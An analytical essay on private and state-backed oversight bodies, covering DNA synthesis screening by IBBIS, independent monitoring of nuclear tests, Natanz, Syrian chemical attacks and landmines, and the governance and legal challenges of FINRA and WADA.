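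IBBIS also works on customer checks, a world map of DNA suppliers, a channel for reporting weaknesses in screening, and international standards. Such a small organisation may have the most influence through standards. Suppliers disagree about which sequences are dangerous, so two honest companies can treat the same order differently. A shared definition would let buyers and regulators compare suppliers, and a government could later write it into law.

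### Deciding who may see hazardous data

In October 2025 IBBIS took on a task closer to governing. Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, with colleagues from screening companies and IBBIS, published a study in the journal Science of how well four screening programs detected harmful proteins designed with AI. The programs missed some, but their makers improved them before publication, and the updated versions caught an average of 97% of the designs most likely to be dangerous.

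The researchers then had to decide how much of their data to share. Scientists normally publish enough for others to repeat their work, but here the details could have helped an attacker. Withholding everything would have prevented other researchers from checking the findings or building better defences. The journal Science agreed to a compromise in which IBBIS holds the sensitive data and code, sorted into tiers by hazard. Applicants must give their identity, institution and purpose, and those IBBIS approves sign an agreement on how they will use the material. The arrangement provides for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes, which is a sensible precaution given its finances.

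IBBIS thus decides who may see hazardous information, though no state has given it that power. Its authority rests on holding the files, on the consent of the authors and the journal, and on the contracts that users sign. It can enforce a refusal by not sending the data, which is more than most private bodies can do. It has much less control once it grants access. Its main remedy then would be to sue or to refuse further access, and it cannot stop a capable team from repeating the research.

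Governments could control access instead by classifying the work, but then only people with one country's security clearance could read it, and many of the DNA suppliers and scientists who need it are in other countries. For a modest set of research files, a private gatekeeper with published rules seems better than either secrecy or full release.

### From guidance to law

The American government published voluntary screening guidance in 2010, a year after the consortium's protocol. In 2024 it adopted a framework that made screening a condition of federal research money, and in May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days. The replacement came 15 months late. In the meantime, from 13 October 2026, a stricter federal standard required suppliers to judge sequences by their function as well as by their resemblance to listed pathogens. Eleven days before that date, the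 government had still not issued the promised guidance, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026).

The White House issued its new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes it as a large improvement. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the desktop printers that make them, only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must check its customers, keep records for at least eight years and use screening software that the standards institute NIST has verified. NIST will also run disguised tests of suppliers and software, whereas the older system mostly relied on companies to vouch for themselves. Flagged orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI.

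Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university. In terms of the earlier model of expulsion, the new policy raises both the value of membership and the chance of detection, neither of which the consortium could have raised by itself. Certification gives suppliers access to a large group of customers, and repeated testing makes it harder for them to cheat unnoticed.

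The policy does not reach privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so it gives suppliers that sell only to them little new reason to screen. A future president could also revise the policy, and NIST's part depends on available funds. Two bills in Congress would cover the whole American market. The Senate version, which Tom Cotton introduced in January, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make suppliers screen orders and customers (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in 2027. Large American DNA companies support such a law.

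British guidance from October 2024 asks suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders but does not require them to. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding duties for sellers as part of a Biotech Act, which needs the agreement of the European Parliament and national governments. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to sell to American laboratories. That is plausible for exporters, but a supplier in China that sells only to Chinese customers would not have this reason to follow American rules.

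### How legitimate is IBBIS?

The five questions for judging an oversight body have different answers for IBBIS's software and for its control of access to data. Consent is a minor problem for the software, because a supplier can inspect the code, try it and drop it. It is more serious for the data, because the study's research team and the journal chose IBBIS as gatekeeper, but the scientists who must apply to it did not, and neither did the public, whom a wrong decision could endanger.

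Those affected include everyone at risk from an engineered disease, and IBBIS can hardly consult them all. They also include researchers at little-known institutions in poorer countries, who may find it harder than a Harvard professor to prove they are trustworthy. If IBBIS turned away many of them, it would invite the same complaint that people in those countries made about private certifiers of timber and fish.

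Funding is a weakness at both INPO and IBBIS, but in different ways. INPO's members pay for their own inspections, while donors support IBBIS. Donor funding lets IBBIS set a standard that DNA companies dislike, but a few donors may shape its priorities, and it could run out of money even if it does nothing wrong. Someone at IBBIS also co-wrote the study whose data it guards, which gave it useful expertise but less distance from the work than an outside judge would have.

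Decisions to grant or refuse access are both hard to challenge. A rejected applicant has no obvious public tribunal, because the Swiss authorities supervise how the foundation uses its assets but do not review its judgments of applicants. Someone who thinks IBBIS shares the data too freely would first have to find out who received it. IBBIS could ease both problems by publishing the number of requests, the share it refused and its reasons in general terms, none of which would help an attacker.

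Publishing suppliers' test results requires more care. Monrad and colleagues want to keep criminals from knowing which company might let an order through, so results from disguised test orders should appear as one rate for the whole industry rather than company by company.

The American policy may settle part of the question of legitimacy by having a public agency test IBBIS's software, Commec. Suppliers to federally funded laboratories will be able to rely on Commec only if NIST verifies it. NIST will also maintain its own list of dangerous sequences, which would give IBBIS less say over what American suppliers must look for. No government has yet taken on a similar check of IBBIS's decisions about who may see the data.

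## Can independent groups check what governments do?

The private bodies described so far mostly oversee companies and scientists. Other private groups monitor governments, which are not members and so cannot be expelled. These groups cannot impose penalties, so their influence depends on producing evidence that governments and voters find hard to dismiss.

### Listening for nuclear tests

In the mid-1980s the United States and the Soviet Union still tested nuclear weapons underground, though they had agreed to limit each explosion to 150 kilotons. President Ronald Reagan's administration opposed a complete ban, partly because it said nobody could verify one. Critics of a ban argued that the Soviet Union could muffle a small test by setting it off in a huge cavern. The administration also said the Soviet Union had probably already broken the 150-kiloton limit.

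The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev suspended his country's nuclear tests in August 1985. That October his adviser, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, proposed that scientists set up their own laboratory to detect nuclear explosions. Three physicists who took part recall him saying, "We do not need anyone's permission to make it" (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, 2026).

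In practice Velikhov did need permission. On 28 May 1986 he signed an agreement for the Soviet Academy of Sciences with the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, to place seismic stations around the main test sites in Kazakhstan and Nevada. The academy was a state institution, so only the American side was private. The Communist Party leadership approved the project on 9 July in a CPSU Central Committee resolution, *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), which also ordered an interview in *Pravda* and a television report. The first station opened the same day.

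*The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987) reports that NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks, mostly from foundations and individuals. By the end of August, three seismic stations stood about 200 km from the Soviet test site. The teams later lowered seismometers into boreholes up to 100 metres deep to avoid surface noise.

When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it made the scientists switch off their instruments around each explosion. An officer flew to every station to seal the equipment, and the stations were out of action about half the time over the next two months. Cochran said the project was meant to show that scientists could detect secret tests, and that the shutdown orders gave outsiders their first advance notice of Soviet tests. A monitoring network is weak if the host can switch it off, though an unexplained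 shutdown order would at least have warned outsiders of a possible test.

The American government also obstructed the work. It quickly licensed the export of the equipment, but would not let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed Nevada sites unless they first watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of the measuring method it preferred. The Soviet government refused this condition, so the two teams had to choose the sites while in California, using slides, maps and rock samples.

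### What the instruments showed

In September 1987 Soviet engineers set off three chemical explosions of 10 or 20 tons near the test site, to imitate a one-kiloton nuclear test muffled by a cavern. By chance, waves from an earthquake south of New Zealand arrived just before those from one of the blasts. Physics Today's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Agreements Yield New Seismic Data* (1987) reports that the two signals were easy to tell apart because the explosion produced higher frequencies. Charles Archambeau, who led the project's seismic research, concluded that stations well over 1,000 km away could detect such a blast.

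The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, was more cautious in 1988. It judged that the United States could confidently monitor tests above 10 kilotons from outside the Soviet Union. Monitoring smaller tests would require stations inside the country and restrictions on large industrial explosions. Below one or two kilotons, the office found no convincing evidence that anyone could distinguish a muffled test from a mining blast. The project therefore weakened the claim that a test ban was unverifiable, but did not show that scientists could identify every test.

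The project also helped to answer the charge that the Soviet Union was exceeding the 150-kiloton limit. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield, or energy, from its seismic magnitude:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + site correction

A and B come from past explosions of known size, and most of those used for the American formula were in Nevada. The hot rock under Nevada absorbs much of the energy, while the cold rock under Kazakhstan transmits it well, so the same bomb looks larger in Kazakhstan. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) gives the example of an American test in Alaska in 1965. The test's yield was 80 kilotons, but the Nevada formula gave 300.

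The new stations in Kazakhstan recorded American tests, providing the first unclassified data on how seismic waves weaken between the two test sites. In *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols*, Cochran (1990) reminded the Senate that the Office of Technology Assessment had concluded that Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), who interviewed participants for a Russian history of the project, found that experts on both sides already knew most of its results. A Norwegian station had recorded a quarter-kiloton Soviet test from 3,800 km away in 1985. Amramina and Pilipenko credit the project mainly with showing the public and politicians what seismology could do. Both were affiliated with the institute that had run the Soviet side, so they may overstate the project's influence.

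### Did governments act on the results?

Politicians responded before the project had produced much data. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest American tests for a year, but the measure was dropped in negotiations with the Senate. Congress imposed a moratorium only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. A treaty banning all tests followed in 1996. It is still not in force because nine states that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so. Von Hippel and colleagues nevertheless say that North Korea is the only nuclear-armed state to have disregarded it since 1998. Both Trump administrations have accused Russia and China of small tests, without giving conclusive evidence.

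The project's effect on monitoring is easier to trace. The American government took over funding for the joint network in 1988. The stations at Arti and Obninsk, set up under a second NRDC agreement, became official monitoring stations under the 1990 rules for verifying the 150-kiloton limit.

Van der Vink and Paine argue that verification was never the main obstacle to a complete ban, because several administrations wanted to keep testing. Better evidence removed an excuse for testing but didn't change the reasons for it. Paine worked for NRDC, but Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official on the other side of the debate, made a similar point. He wrote in 1988 that time spent on irrelevant monitoring techniques would make it easier to "stave off" demands for a ban.

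In September 1987, members of Congress visiting the project's stations got permission to see a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that the Reagan administration said broke a 1972 treaty on missile defence. The visitors agreed that it would break the treaty if it ever operated, but thought it shoddy and unsuited to the military purpose that the Pentagon suspected. Two years later the Soviet government admitted the breach and began to demolish the radar.

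### Exiles, satellites and Natanz

The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group, relied on informants to expose the enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002. Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002) reports that the council cited sources inside the Iranian government. The council was wrong about the site's main purpose, describing it as a fuel production plant and research laboratory.

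Satellite images let outsiders check part of the claim. The Institute for Science and International Security, a small research group in Washington, used the exiles' rough directions to search a commercial archive. It found a picture from 16 September 2002, according to Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes. CNN broadcast images of Natanz on 12 December, and the State Department publicly accused Iran the next day, as the Acronym Institute's *US Alleges Clandestine Nuclear Activity in Iran* (2003) records. The pictures showed that Iran was burying large buildings, but not what it would put in them. IAEA inspectors had to go inside to find out, and they needed Iran's agreement to do so.

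The exiles may not have been the first to find Natanz. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on weapons policy, cites reporting by the journalist Mark Hibbs that American intelligence had suspected the site for about a year and had given the IAEA its coordinates shortly before the exiles spoke. If so, the exiles' contribution was to make the site public, which still mattered because governments could no longer handle the issue privately. Gerami and Goldschmidt (2012), in *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002-2006*, credit the revelations with starting one of the IAEA's most intensive inspections.

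The group was also openly partisan. It belonged to the People's Mujahedin, which wanted to overthrow Iran's government and was then listed by the United States as a terrorist organisation. Some journalists have reported that Israeli intelligence supplied the information about Natanz, which the group denies. Its later record is mixed. In February 2003 it accused a company registered as a watchmaker of enrichment work, and inspectors eventually found traces of enriched uranium at the company's workshop. In 2015 it said there was a secret enrichment plant near Tehran and showed a photograph of a heavy door, but independent analysts traced the picture to an Iranian safe company's website.

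Commercial images have since become much better and cheaper. In 2021 American researchers used them to find more than 100 missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert. Some Chinese commentators suggested that the sites were wind farms, but the Pentagon later confirmed the silos. The US military command responsible for nuclear weapons cited the discovery as support for its own warnings about China, which shows that independent findings can serve one government's case. Governments can also restrict access to images. Until 2020, American rules stopped US satellite companies from selling detailed images of Israel.

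### Videos from Syria

After gas attacks, Syrians filmed victims, craters and pieces of weapons in closer detail than satellites could show, and posted the videos online. Investigators such as Bellingcat, which the British blogger Eliot Higgins founded in 2014, matched landmarks in the videos to satellite images, estimated times from shadows, and compared the fragments with known weapons. Anyone with the same files can repeat this work, which is an advantage over secret intelligence. But a video cannot reliably identify a nerve agent, and the investigators cannot tell whether someone moved the fragments before filming them.

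Independent groups have made mistakes. After the Ghouta attack of 2013, Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, traced the rockets' paths back to a government base more than 9 km away. Other analysts then calculated that the main type of rocket could fly only about 2 km, which led some people to doubt that the government was responsible. Higgins replied that government forces also held ground within the shorter range, so the error cast more doubt on the launch site than on who fired the rockets.

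The attack on Douma in 2018 caused a longer dispute. Forensic Architecture, a research group at the University of London, built a digital model of a balcony where one of the gas cylinders was found, and concluded that the cylinder had fallen from the air. In a leaked assessment, an OPCW engineer thought it more likely that someone had placed the cylinders by hand. OPCW investigators eventually blamed a Syrian air force helicopter.

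Governments acted before that finding. France published its case for bombing Syria a week after the attack, before its laboratories had any samples. The case relied on online photographs and videos as well as French intelligence. Online evidence can therefore help justify military action before anyone has had time to test it properly.

Russia calls Bellingcat a tool of Western intelligence. The group has taken grants from the National Endowment for Democracy, which the US Congress funds. This funding is a good reason to ask whether Bellingcat investigates Western governments as readily as their opponents. It is a weaker reason to doubt a particular finding, because a sceptic can check evidence such as the location of a crater without trusting whoever paid for the analysis.

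### Reporting on a treaty without inspectors

The Landmine Monitor reports every year on whether governments are following the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, whose members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer mines designed to kill people. Members can question one another and vote to send a fact-finding team, but they have no permanent inspectors. The Monitor's researchers do some of the work inspectors would do, using governments' own reports, casualty records, news coverage, interviews and field visits.

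The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor counted at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants in 2025, the most since 2020. Its researchers acknowledge in Süddeutsche Zeitung's *So viele Opfer durch Landminen wie seit 2020 nicht mehr* (2026) that the true figure is probably higher. An early version of the count, *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* (2026), covered 40 countries, and the Monitor said it would revise the data as more records arrived.

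The Monitor is not neutral, because it does research for the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which Human Rights Watch helped to found, and several governments have helped to pay for its work. Its 2026 report is more credible for criticising Ukraine, a treaty member that many of those governments support. According to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), the report found that Ukraine was making and using banned mines, including 3D-printed ones and others dropped by drones. The evidence against the United States, which never joined the treaty, was more tentative. According to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026), the report says American forces "may have" scattered anti-vehicle mines near populated parts of Iran in March 2026. Outside researchers had identified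 the locations from photographs and videos.

Exposing violations has sometimes made a government respond. In 2013, after journalists and campaigners gathered evidence of mines near Yemen's capital, the Yemeni government admitted violating the Mine Ban Treaty and promised to investigate, though war soon interrupted the inquiry. Publicity has much less effect on governments that reject the rule openly, because they have already announced what a watchdog would reveal. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal from the treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that they cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines.

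### Why entry still needs consent

These groups can work without a government's permission because evidence crosses borders. Seismic waves travel through the ground, residents can send videos abroad, and international law does not require satellite owners to ask before photographing a country. Earthquake researchers run many instruments outside the official test-ban network. A seismologist quoted by NSF (1996), the US science agency, compared this monitoring to a global "neighborhood watch". But an investigator who wants to inspect a building or take a soil sample must enter the country. The government can refuse a visa, and its police can arrest anyone who enters without one.

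A treaty can give a private body limited power to check what governments do. The International Committee of the Red Cross, founded in 1863, is an association under Swiss law whose governing members are Swiss citizens who choose their own successors. The Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has joined, give its delegates the right to visit prisoners of war and interned civilians and to interview them without witnesses. The delegates need the approval of the government holding the detainees, and in a civil war the Red Cross may only offer its services.

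Groups given this kind of access usually have a duty to be discreet. The Red Cross reports its findings privately to the authorities and goes public only in exceptional cases. In 2003 its delegates told American commanders about the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. The public learned of it the next year from leaked photographs, which put far more pressure on the American government to prosecute the guards than the private report had. But the delegates might not have been allowed into the prison without the Red Cross's reputation for discretion.

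A visit can also mislead the visitor. In June 1944 Nazi officials cleaned up the Theresienstadt ghetto and staged scenes of normal life for a Red Cross delegate, who wrote a favourable report. The 1949 Geneva Conventions gave later delegates stronger rights, but the Red Cross cannot force a government to open a prison, and governments supply most of its money. Since 2022 Russia has kept Red Cross delegates away from many Ukrainian prisoners of war, although the conventions entitle them to visit.

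## What changes when governments stand behind a private body?

The Geneva Conventions gave the Red Cross a right to visit prisoners, but no power to punish a government that mistreats them. Governments have backed a few other private bodies more strongly, making those bodies' penalties hard to escape. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) disciplines American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets the drug rules for international sport, and governments share control of it with sports organisations.

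### A body that brokers must join

Congress requires securities brokers and dealers to join a national association, and FINRA is that association. In *Frank Black v. SEC* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina describes FINRA as a private, not-for-profit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A brokerage that FINRA expels can no longer deal with the public, whereas a timber company can still sell timber after losing its certificate.

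If the law makes membership a condition of doing business, a private body can enforce much stricter rules without getting any better at catching cheats. In the earlier model of expulsion, membership was worth 30 a year to a firm, and the most expensive rule the body could enforce cost about 21.4. Suppose the firm's whole business brings in 200 a year before compliance costs. Expulsion would now cost the firm all of that income, so M rises from 30 to 200 and the limit rises to about 143.

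FINRA had 3,184 member firms in 2025, according to Investment Executive's *U.S. brokers post strong growth* (2026), and FINRA (2026) counted 639,723 registered representatives working at those firms. Members' fees fund its work, and it receives no taxpayer money. The fees came to $1.4 billion in 2025, according to Barnes's *FINRA returns US$100 million to members, 17 months after announcing fee hike* (2026). Most private overseers have far less income and cannot make an industry pay them, whereas FINRA's members must pay or close.

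From 2020 to 2024, FINRA expelled 19 firms, imposed 1,102 industry bars and 1,700 suspensions on individuals, and ordered about $400 million in fines and repayment of illegal profits. These figures come from its *Key Statistics* and include some cases that FINRA handled for stock exchanges. Expulsion is rare, at about four firms a year out of more than 3,000, but it happens often enough for firms to believe the threat.

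These numbers do not show whether investors are safer, and a fall in penalties is hard to interpret. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which counts cases differently from FINRA, found 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 552 the year before. Without one $26 million fine against the brokerage Robinhood, total fines would have fallen by 15%. In the InvestmentNews article *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026), Brian Rubin, who helped write the study, attributed the decline partly to a strong stock market and said FINRA had been settling more problems informally. Fewer penalties could mean that firms are behaving better, or that FINRA has become more lenient with the firms that fund it.

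FINRA's main protection against capture by those firms is a requirement that public governors outnumber industry governors on its board. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes a persistent worry that the public governors may develop their own conflicts of interest.

### An appeal that took ten years

A member accused of breaking the rules goes before a three-person FINRA panel and can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council. An appeal normally suspends the penalty until the council decides. The member can then appeal to the SEC, which can uphold, change or cancel the penalty. FINRA has to notify the SEC of every final penalty, so the agency can also review a case that nobody has appealed. After the SEC rules, the member can go to a federal appeals court.

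This is far more protection than most private bodies offer, but it can be very slow. In September 2015 FINRA charged Frank Black, who owned a small brokerage in North Carolina. Its panel fined him and his firm $243,000 and barred him for life. The council reduced the fines but kept the bar, and Black appealed to the SEC in May 2019. The SEC took more than four and a half years to decide. It then lifted the bar, partly because FINRA had been late in handing over notes from its investigation, and left a fine of $73,500.

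An appeal to the SEC does not automatically suspend a penalty, so Black spent all that time under a ban that was later overturned. The SEC, the public agency meant to protect him from the private one, caused the longest delay. His case is now before a federal appeals court. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, a legal campaign group that supports him, complains in a press release, *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026), that he waited ten years for a court to hear the merits.

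### How much public power can a state hand over?

American courts have long limited what Congress may delegate to private parties. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set working hours for the rest. Four years later it accepted another coal law, under which producers proposed prices and a federal commission made the decision. Since then, courts have mainly asked whether the private body is subordinate to a public one.

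In 2022, a FINRA panel found that Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, had misused customers' money and charged them unfair prices. It ordered the firm to repay more than $2.3 million and to stop these practices. According to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*, FINRA later concluded that Alpine had broken this order more than 35,000 times, and in April 2023 it began a fast-track procedure to expel the firm.

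In November 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington issued a preliminary ruling that FINRA could not use the fast track to expel Alpine until the SEC had fully reviewed the decision or the deadline for requesting a review had passed, as Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling* explains. Otherwise a private body could have put a company out of business before any public official had considered the case. FINRA changed its rules to match the ruling, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025.

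One judge, Justin Walker, would have gone further, because the SEC does not control FINRA's investigations, prosecutions or first decisions. Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* points out that earlier in the same case, Walker had described FINRA's activities as under government control from start to finish. The apparent contradiction reflects two ways to challenge any state-backed private body. Critics can argue that the government supervises FINRA too little if it is private, or that, if it is really part of the government, the president should appoint its leaders and the Constitution should protect the people it prosecutes.

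FINRA responds that it is private and closely supervised. On 23 April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell agreed and dismissed Alpine's whole lawsuit. She found that FINRA is subordinate to the SEC "at every turn", in AltsWire's words, and that many of its actions have no legal effect without the SEC's approval. Alpine plans to appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

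Howell did not decide whether people facing FINRA's fines have a right to a jury, and said Alpine would have to raise that question in an appeals court. The question has been more pressing since 2024, when the Supreme Court held that the SEC itself must go before a jury to seek fines for fraud. Another appeals court ruled in 2026 that FINRA could discipline a brokerage owner who had never registered with it, but InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026) reports that the court also voiced doubts about trials without juries. In October a broker asked the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to FINRA's in-house fines, according to Corso's *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* (2026).

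For now, American law lets a private body write rules and punish its members if a public agency can overrule it, and can do so before the most drastic penalty takes effect. That condition makes sense for a brokerage, whose customers can usually get their money back. It would be more dangerous for a laboratory with a leaking containment system, which should not stay open while officials review the penalty. A private body overseeing such laboratories would need a public regulator that can order an immediate shutdown, as the nuclear regulator did at Peach Bottom.

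### When safety rules look like collusion

Antitrust law, which forbids competitors to conspire against customers or rivals, is a greater problem for private bodies that no government agency supervises. When companies agree on a costly rule and refuse to deal with anyone who ignores it, courts often cannot tell from the rule alone whether the companies are protecting the public or keeping out a cheaper competitor.

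A private body that restricts competition for safety reasons can still break American antitrust law. Engineers once had a professional rule against competitive bidding, and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. In 2015 the court also ruled against North Carolina's dental board, a state agency run mostly by practising dentists, which had ordered cheaper competitors to stop whitening teeth. Being a state agency was not enough to give the board the state's immunity, because state officials had not actively supervised it. FINRA is in a stronger position, since the SEC approves its rules and reviews its penalties.

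In September 2026 this became a public argument about AI. People in industry and government had suggested that companies developing frontier AI needed legal protection to cooperate on safety. Some wanted an antitrust exemption covering only specified conversations about safety. A broader idea would have let companies coordinate how fast they develop new models. Mondaq, a legal commentary website, collected the responses of two current and two former antitrust officials, none of whom supported an exemption.

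Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use it to keep out smaller ones. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work and offered a meeting to any frontier company with a concern. He cited as a model a 2014 statement by both agencies that competitors could share technical information about cyberattacks, and his department was reportedly considering similar guidance for AI. Their predecessors under President Joe Biden largely agreed. Lina Khan said that AI had no exemption from existing laws, and Jonathan Kanter said that legitimate cooperation on safety did not need an exemption.

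The officials are probably right about exchanging information. If one company finds a way to make chatbots explain how to build a weapon, it can warn the others without discussing prices or release dates. The officials are less convincing about enforcement. A rule that no member may release a model until it passes a joint test would restrict what competitors can sell and when, which is much closer to what antitrust law forbids. Guidance from the two agencies would only describe when those agencies would sue. Other companies and state governments could still sue the members, and under American law a successful private plaintiff can collect three times its losses.

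Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable too, since a rich company can more easily pass an expensive test. Supervision could address both worries better than a blanket exemption, because an agency that had to approve each joint rule could reject any that mainly hurt smaller competitors.

### An anti-doping agency with many governments behind it

American law can make membership of a private body compulsory only for firms that want to do business in the United States. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) reaches further because nearly every government supports it. Although it is a private foundation, it has punished an organisation in a powerful country against that country's will. The comparison with dangerous technologies is limited, because doping mainly harms the athletes who dope and the competitors they beat. Doping tests are also frequent and their results fairly clear, so overseers learn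 much faster than they could from rare disasters.

WADA was founded in 1999 and, like IBBIS, is a foundation under Swiss law. Its highest authority is a board of 42 people, divided equally between sport and governments (WADA, 2025). Each side pays half the budget. Sports federations, Olympic committees and national anti-doping agencies sign the World Anti-Doping Code, which binds them much as a contract would. Governments do not sign a private foundation's code, so they joined a UNESCO convention in which they promise to support the Code's principles.

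WADA's conflict with Russia began with a German television documentary in December 2014. Investigators appointed by WADA confirmed widespread cheating, and in November 2015 its board declared Russia's anti-doping agency, RUSADA, in breach of the code. A second inquiry found in 2016 that Russia's sports ministry had directed a scheme to hide failed drug tests, and that a laboratory at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi had swapped athletes' samples.

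At first WADA could do little more than declare a breach and leave each sport to decide how to respond. Since April 2018, its rules have let it propose specific penalties. If the accused organisation disputes them, the case goes to the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne, and everyone who has signed the code must carry out the court's decision.

WADA soon used the new rules. It had required RUSADA to obtain the Moscow laboratory's original records, and when it collected them in January 2019, it found that someone had deleted and altered data. RUSADA replied that it was not responsible for any tampering. In *World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020), the Court of Arbitration for Sport rejected this defence because, under the code, an organisation that fails to meet a requirement is in breach even if its government caused the failure. This was hard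 on RUSADA, whose outspoken director had lost his job in August 2020, officially over spending on taxis (Play the Game, 2020). But without such a rule, WADA could not punish anyone when a government did the cheating itself.

### Why the arbitrators halved the penalty

WADA asked for four years of penalties, and in December 2020 the arbitrators imposed two. During that time, Russia could not host or bid for the Olympics or world championships, and its flag and anthem could not officially appear at them. Its athletes could still compete in its national colours, and they could wear the word "Russia" if "neutral athlete" was equally prominent. RUSADA also had to pay $1.27 million towards the cost of the investigation and a fine of at most $100,000.

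The arbitrators accepted that they had the power to impose four years, but considered it disproportionate. WADA's standard penalties for a first breach of this kind could be shorter, and WADA had said it wanted the penalty to cover only one summer and one winter Games. Two years covered both, because the pandemic had moved the Tokyo Games to 2021. The arbitrators also wanted to encourage a new generation of Russian athletes to compete honestly.

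They acknowledged that neither they nor WADA could give orders to Russian officials, who had never signed the code. They could only order other signatories to keep those officials out of sporting boards and major events. A host country's head of state could still invite anyone, and Vladimir Putin attended the opening of the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing as Xi Jinping's guest.

This was a mild punishment for a state that had run a doping scheme and then tampered with the evidence. Russians won about 70 medals in Tokyo under the initials of their Olympic committee. Still, few private bodies could have imposed any penalty on a great power's sporting system. WADA could because Russia wanted to take part in competitions that other signatories control. A government that wants a secret weapon usually doesn't need others to admit it to anything.

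RUSADA remains in breach of the code. Russia changed its sports law in June 2026, and Witold Bańka, WADA's president, accepted the new text that November. According to Sport-Express, a Russian newspaper hostile to WADA, he also said that he had very little trust in RUSADA and that WADA would have to inspect it first, but that drone attacks on Moscow made a visit difficult.

### The Chinese swimmers and the American dues

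WADA's dispute with the United States is about whether it treats powerful countries too gently. In 2021, before the Tokyo Olympics, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for a banned heart drug. China's anti-doping agency concluded that traces of the drug in a hotel kitchen had contaminated them, and let them compete. WADA accepted the explanation, and the public learned of the case only in 2024. In July of that year, an investigator found that WADA had not mishandled the case, but RNZ (2025) notes that WADA had selected him.

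The United States responded by withholding its dues for 2024, 2025 and 2026, first under President Biden and then under President Trump. It now owes $11,425,221, according to Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026). Congress set aside money for the latest payment on the condition that outside experts first audit WADA's leadership. WADA refuses conditions on dues and says that independent auditors already check its accounts every year.

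WADA's only automatic penalty for a country that does not pay was the loss of its seat on the executive committee, and the United States lost its seat in January 2025. Stronger penalties proved harder to adopt. In March 2026, the committee's agenda included a proposal to exclude officials of non-paying governments from major events, which raised the possibility of barring Trump from the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles. WADA replied that any new rule would not apply to those Games, and postponed the discussion. Rahul Gupta, who had represented the United States on the committee, told the Associated Press that the idea was "ludicrous" because a Swiss foundation could not keep an American president out of a stadium in his own country (*WADA to weigh barring Trump, U.S. officials from L.A. Olympics*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

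Losing the American contribution has harmed WADA, but not severely. The contribution for 2026, about $4 million, was nearly 8% of the budget. Because the Olympic movement matches what governments pay, the total loss could reach about 15% of the budget. WADA has cut research grants and left some jobs unfilled, but its 2027 budget is still 8.5% higher than this year's.

The American demand for an outside inquiry into the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) is fair, because an overseer should not choose who judges it. Travis Tygart, head of the US Anti-Doping Agency, makes this argument in *Statement from USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart*, although WADA oversees his agency. Withholding dues to force an inquiry is harder to defend. If one government may pay only when it is satisfied, Russia and China may do the same, and WADA would have a reason to be lenient with whoever pays most.

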